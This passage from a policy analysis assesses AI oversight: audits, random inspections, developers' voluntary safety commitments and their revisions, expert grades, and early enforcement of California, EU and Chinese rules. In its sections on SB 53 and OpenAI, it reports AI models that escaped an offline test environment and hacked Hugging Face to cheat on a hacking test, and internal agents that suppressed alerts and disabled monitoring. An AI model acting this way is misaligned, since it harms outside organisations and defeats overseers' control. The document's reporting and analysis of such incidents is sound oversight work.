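Campaigners liken AI auditors to accountants, as in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Companies choose and pay both kinds of auditor, which limits how reassuring the comparison is. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put financial auditors under an oversight board but did not require companies to change them regularly.

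Auditors of carbon offsets work under the same arrangement. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that two scholars, Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, blamed the auditors' failures on economic incentives and unconscious bias towards clients. Verra, which certifies offset projects, answered in *Beyond the Headlines* that from 2,485 projects, the scholars had picked 95 already known to have overstated their credits. Verra is right that such a sample cannot show how often auditors fail. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence because the engineers checked plants without knowing which audits were false.

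An AI version of the Gujarat system could require developers to pay into a fund, which a public body would use to hire licensed assessors at a fixed fee. A second team would repeat some of the tests. If Larkfield's assessor reported that 1 attack in 100 succeeded, but the second team succeeded with 10 in 100 given the same time and access, the assessor would earn less and might lose its licence.

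Paying assessors for accuracy would work for questions that a second team can check, such as whether a safeguard holds, whether the model's weights are secure or whether staff followed the safety framework. It would work less well for the broadest question in the FRONTIER Act, whether the safeguards are adequate, because no instrument can measure adequacy the way one can measure smoke. It could even lead assessors to concentrate on whatever the second team was likely to check.

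The main objection is that few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The newsletter writer amuse warns that the FRONTIER Act could create a bottleneck, and imagines a town with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment. A random draw might also send Larkfield's hacking model to a team of biologists. A new assessor every year would spend much of its time learning how the company's systems work.

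These are good reasons not to assign assessors by lottery every year. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also thought auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but added that recent American experience showed this incentive was not enough without oversight.

A shortage of qualified assessors is a much weaker objection to central payment than to assigning assessors by lottery. A fund can pay an assessor even if only one is qualified, and an official can match assessors to models by expertise until there are enough for a lottery. Good pay might also attract more assessors, since more auditors volunteered for the new system in Gujarat than it could use. The fund would need protection from political interference, because an official who picks the assessor could favour or punish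 a developer.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to have less influence over their auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying them. They suggest standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Where no single organisation has all the skills, several could work together. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review each year whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent. The review would reveal a shortage or a conflict of interest, but Congress or the Commerce Department would have to address it.

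### Random safety inspections

A government can also send its own inspectors. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

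Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony under the same title, that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and that the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

The finding of no job loss is fairly solid, since the plausible range for the effect on employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The finding on sales is much less precise, because the data were consistent with a fall of as much as 8.4%.

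The direct saving in injury claims was about $33,000 per firm over five years. Levine also estimated a saving of $98,000 to $197,000 when indirect costs such as lost production are included. That range is much less certain because it relies on a survey in which executives estimated indirect costs at two to five times the direct ones.

A larger study of federal inspections found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a lottery among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Over about four years, those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, a result just short of statistical significance. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and inspectors later visited 24% of those not chosen, so the comparison would understate any benefit. The study found no significant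 effect on business.

The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

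An AI inspector would have fewer agreed standards to enforce than these inspectors did, and catastrophes, unlike injuries, are too rare to count. The results therefore apply best to ordinary duties, such as securing a model's weights or following a published framework.

Inspectors can use random checks even when there are only a few developers, by choosing at random among a company's claims instead of among companies. Suppose a developer makes 50 specific claims about its safeguards and 10 are false. An inspector who checks 10 claims at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one false claim, and the developer cannot prepare only the claims that will be checked.

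Incident reports can mislead later evaluations of such inspections. Inspectors often make companies keep better records, which can make safety appear to get worse, so Levine used insurance claims instead. In the late 1980s, injury rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. After an AI law takes effect, reported incidents could similarly rise just because companies have become more honest.

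Voluntary programmes, by contrast, can look more effective than they are. The federal agency runs one for employers with good safety practices and reports that members have injury rates far below their industry averages. Levine pointed out that employers need a below-average rate to join and stay in, so members would have below-average rates even if the programme did nothing.

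## How far developers have kept voluntary commitments

AI developers' voluntary promises are even harder to evaluate than the workplace programme, because most leading American developers have signed some, leaving few similar companies that haven't. Researchers have instead checked the promises against what the companies published, traced how the companies rewrote them, and asked experts for grades.

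### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

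The companies said they would follow these commitments until laws covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that was second best. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did.

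In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found only 12 published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

A typical framework names a dangerous capability, the safeguards a model with that capability needs, and what happens if those safeguards are missing. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a biological or chemical weapon. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" threshold, and even during development for one at its "Critical" threshold. Of the twelve frameworks, METR found that nine set capability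 thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. In each case, the company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

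The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats.

The average includes some scores that are too high and others that are too low. Companies that made no audio or images, for instance, automatically received full marks for labelling such content, while some signatories that barely develop their own models lost points for not describing how they protect the weights.

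A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Larkfield could run a strict programme against insider theft, keep it secret so that thieves learned nothing about it, and score zero. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves. A company could also get the point by describing a programme that works badly.

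The scores therefore measure how much of the companies' compliance outsiders can see, which matters almost as much for self-governance as compliance itself.

The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Its members are also some of the richest companies on the list, with the most staff to write reports and the most press scrutiny, so membership may not explain their higher scores.

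### How companies rewrite their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by removing it from its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available version of the twelve published frameworks. Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. The paper traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether the company's own announcement or change log disclosed what had changed.

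A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. Zhu called it announced if the company's account identified the change and its direction, partly announced if the account only pointed to the commitment or its general type, and silent if the account did not mention it. The "silent revision rate" then has two versions:

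- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

In the eight pairs for which the company had published an account of its changes, the account didn't clearly describe 64% of the 392 material changes. This is the strict rate, which includes changes covered only by a vague remark. The lenient rate, which counts only changes the account left out entirely, was 30%.

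| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
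| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them Meta's. If these are included, a little under half of all changes were weakenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

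Some of the changes removed details that would let an outsider catch a violation. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, giving the example of twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes omitted this.

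The lenient figure is more reliable than the strict one. Zhu worked alone and wrote the coding rules, and Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the 710 decisions one by one, and later did the same for every decision on which repeat runs by Claude disagreed. No other person checked the results independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time on whether it had fully announced, partly announced or omitted the change.

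The strict rate also depends on the unit counted. It is 64% for single commitments and 49% for whole sections. Every material change has equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as dropping a promise to keep a list.

The study does not assess whether each change was sensible, and a company may have good reasons to drop a badly drafted rule. Zhu also warns against assuming that a company is hiding a change it leaves out of an announcement, because the people who write announcements may describe only the parts they worked on. The easiest remedy is to publish a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

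### The retreat from pledges to pause

Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company in that case to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a list of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) described as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

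Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it said its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, it said the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it said one company might be unable to build the safeguards it would need for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

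Competition is a factor in all of these cases. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

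These reasons are credible. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a team will not stay careful if its rivals do not, and regulators also face the problem of ambiguous tests. But a pledge to pause is useful when a company cannot build the safeguards it needs, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected to have that problem. Rivals had little reason to match a promise that Anthropic could cancel once it became hard to keep.

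Anthropic's policy always allowed for revision, so whether the company broke its word depends partly on what counts as breaking it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. In a second post on the new policy, the blogger writes that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

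According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and some of the four companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. This is a serious admission about the limits of self-governance from two of the companies with the most developed frameworks.

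Companies sometimes slow down even when no pledge obliges them to. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, an AI agent OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic also recently delayed training its next model. In both cases the company decided when to slow down and for how long, and outsiders could neither require the slowdown nor extend it.

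### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades companies twice a year on how well they manage risk. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence, gathered up to June 3, came from public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Each reviewer gave letter grades for the six areas against an absolute standard and chose their own weights. The institute then averaged the grades.

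| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
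| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said at the release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share these concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of far more capable systems. It is less clear that the panel's views affected the ranking, which has the same companies on top as Wang and colleagues' scores.

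The survey may have affected the ranking more. The four companies that did not answer it took the last four places, and the grades don't separate the effect of poor safety from the effect of not answering. Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the controls they need. Its customers can do that, but anyone who downloads the weights can also remove controls.

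Mistral's last place is weak evidence against European regulation, even though it is the only European company in the index. The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the cut-off for evidence, and those rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, came out in December and measures how much companies disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on the economy. It found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, averaging around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top.

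Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which in 2025 revised its criteria and graded companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. Meta was in both editions, and its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the new criteria may explain part of that drop too. Openness also doesn't guarantee safety. IBM leads this index, yet Wang and colleagues' study gave it a zero for documenting how it protects model weights.

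### Reviewers with inside access

Readers cannot tell from public documents alone whether a company judges its own risks correctly. Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must have outsiders review it in certain circumstances. In October 2026, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's August report that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes.

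In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic's favourable conclusion was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion could therefore stop being true as the models improve, possibly without Anthropic noticing.

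Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could criticise its reasoning but could not check most of its facts.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models of mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that Anthropic's report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The review tests a safety framework more directly than any of the indexes do, because every later step in the framework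 depends on the company recognising when it has reached a threshold.

Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct its account. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to make matching changes to the public report. METR's reviews are still a weak substitute for an inspection the company cannot refuse, because Anthropic agreed to each of them. METR's ties to Anthropic, which David Sacks objects to, do not seem to have made the reviews lenient.

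### What developers did before any law required it

Voluntary commitments have also had some success. No law required a safety framework when Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic also says its framework pushed it to develop filters against biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 with other, stricter safeguards. Some other companies have added similar filters, according to Anthropic. In this case a voluntary threshold led to a concrete precaution, although Anthropic is the only source for that causal link.

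Developers also began publishing system cards and letting outsiders test their models before any law required either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. The study examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public for about four months in 2026 while it strengthened their safeguards.

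*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislator trying to specify thresholds in early 2023 would have had almost nothing to copy. Self-governance therefore let companies try out rules before legislators wrote them, which partly answers the worry that officials know too little to regulate.

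However, these steps were voluntary only in that no law required them. The White House asked for the 2023 commitments, governments hosted the Seoul summit, and the companies knew that legislation might follow. Like the factories that Short and Toffel studied, AI companies may have kept more of their promises because governments were watching.

### Whether customers and investors reward caution

If the market rewarded safety, companies would have a lasting reason to keep their promises. The best evidence that it sometimes does comes from companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that these companies are considerably more transparent than the others. The four of them earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models, including the data they use. Business buyers may demand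 this information because they risk lawsuits over what they buy. But four companies are a small sample, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they scored reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it rather than on industry-wide incentives.

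Caution can also lose a developer customers. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing safety measures that had lost Anthropic business. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the list in full. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate biologists, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win sales by advertising looser filters. He also thinks that delaying the Mythos-class models probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

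Amodei had an obvious interest in making the sacrifices look large. thezvi accepts they were substantial but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Still, the example of the filters is plausible because the buyer and the potential victim are different people. A biologist whose request is blocked loses time, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have died in an attack. Responsible Care had the same weakness with pollution, which also harmed people other than the buyers.

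Anthropic has the highest safety grade of the nine companies and has grown quickly, so caution has not ruined its business. But its success does not settle whether customers reward safety, because they may have bought its models for their ability to write good software. Revenue also pays for safety researchers, which could link revenue to grades even if no customer cared about safety. A better test would be which model buyers choose when two of similar quality and price differ clearly in safety.

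There is even less evidence about investors, because none of these indexes compares companies' grades with their share prices or the terms on which they raise money. Public grades may instead influence companies internally, through concern for their reputation. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. But answering a survey is a small concession, and four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause while the institute was grading them.

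## How release laws have worked so far

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers since August 2. China has required approval of public chatbots for more than three years.

A release law can produce documents without changing what companies do, or change what they do without reducing harm. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in laws that make developers disclose their training data. The required summaries often contain too little for their stated purpose, officials can hardly check them by examining the finished model, and nobody has to act on what they reveal. There is likewise plenty of evidence about the documents that release laws produce, some about companies' conduct, and very little about harm.

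### California's law and the attack on Hugging Face

Most of the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires existed before the law did. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all published one by December 2025, so the law mainly made it riskier for them to ignore what they had written. In February 2026, according to Fortune, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can make them vague, which would leave a court to work out what the company had promised.

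A bigger test of release laws came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

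OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An incident generally has to involve a death or injury to be reportable. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

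There is no public count yet of the incidents that developers have reported to California. The best figure comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI, which told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The public has therefore learned more about such incidents from a single investigation than from SB 53's reporting system in its first eleven months.

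California also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what these disclosures should contain. They suggest questions such as how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. An honest answer to the last question would give officials something to follow up, unlike a general statement that risks are low.

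*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, is the fullest account of how California should run SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state lets companies design their own precautions and then verifies their claims, because the companies have most of the expertise. They see the law largely as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure it receives enough reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Three contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the system well, but some have a stake in it.

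The first two gaps are serious because they mean California currently relies much more on trust than on verification. The state has no routine inspections or compulsory audits, and its officials had no right to a report on the year's best-known loss-of-control incident.

The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027, so they have no record of compliance or enforcement yet.

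### Whether OpenAI changed because of the law

OpenAI did change its conduct after the attack, but the order of events makes it hard to give the laws much credit.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Discloses the attack | |
| August 2 | | The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| August 18 | Reports stronger containment, wider monitoring and slower training | |
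| August 22 | Asks California to strengthen SB 53 | |
| August 24 | | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to developers |
| By October 1 | | California has opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena |
| November 16 | | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI reported its main changes before any of the formal demands in the table. It may have expected those demands, since the AI Office's powers had just taken effect, but it also had other reasons to act, including embarrassment, customers' questions and the danger of another attack.

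OpenAI's requested amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the request a "surprising 180". A year earlier, according to Diario TI, OpenAI had warned Newsom about the cost of differing state rules. By August 2026 it was already widening its own monitoring, so the amendment would have cost it less than a rival that had not started. The amendment still has merit, because it would cover a danger that SB 53 largely misses.

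The changes did not end the problem. An internal OpenAI model got onto the internet in September, and in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Some of these discoveries may be the result of more careful searching, so they don't prove that OpenAI's systems became less safe. But they do mean that nobody can yet cite a fall in incidents as evidence that either the laws or OpenAI's own measures worked.

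### Older laws against unfair business

California could not use SB 53's reporting duty, so it turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed.

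OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to technical reports it had published and safeguards it had added. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would together pay $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. Counting each person misled could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants the court to take profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes in how the company works, and these remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. SB 53 gives officials no comparable power to redesign a developer's testing.

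The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is examining developers under a similar law. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

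The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. These tests work well against a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have. They work less well when a company admits a danger and goes ahead, or when the victim is an outsider, such as a hospital, rather than a customer. The FTC also usually can't seek a fine unless a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

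These cases are the best current test of David Sacks's argument that existing law is enough. They partly support him, since officials could investigate and sue without new legislation. But California sued four months after the attack, a ruling may take years, and developers will not know until then what the law requires of their tests. Existing law therefore has compliance costs too, and Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could be expensive and force changes in how it designs its models.

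The suit also suggests that disclosure laws can help prosecutors. When a company has to publish how it manages risk, a prosecutor can compare what it published with what it actually did.

### Europe's first requests

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

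Before August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to developers. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and still prefers them to using its formal powers. If the talks fail, it can now demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine or have a model withdrawn.

The AI Office's only known enforcement actions so far are demands for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to August 24. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers, had found the Commission very cooperative until then.

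In one set of requests, the European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. The other set concerned copyright. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

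The second set is the clearest evidence of how far companies have obeyed any of these laws. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had not produced even a basic document. Some may not be in breach, because developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Arab48 reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv. If the Euronews account is right, the new powers already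 mean in practice that developers no longer decide how much the regulator sees.

The case may fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers the companies' tests, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exemption would be easier to claim for the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack than for GPT-5.6, which some companies had been using since June. If the lawyers are right about both models, the West's strictest law on frontier models would not apply to the most dangerous thing a frontier developer is known to have done in 2026.

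The Commission is also building its own secure facilities to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These should help it check what companies write. But neither the requests nor the replies are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has changed its safeguards in response.

This secrecy also helps explain why Mistral, a French company that signed the Code, came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking. Signatories send their safety reports to the AI Office in confidence, while the institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey that Mistral did not answer. A company could therefore comply fully with European law and get a poor grade. The ranking still shows that signing the Code had not made Mistral open with the public about safety.

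### Approval before launch in China

China has the largest working system of approval before release. Under rules that took effect on August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice that includes every general chatbot. A technical standard issued in February 2024 set out what the company had to show:

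1. It checks its sources of training data and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
3. It tests the model on a sample of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It tests whether the model refuses the right questions. The model must decline at least 95% of those it should not answer, but no more than 5% of ordinary ones.
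5. The regulator's provincial office reviews the results and can question the model itself, and the national office then decides.

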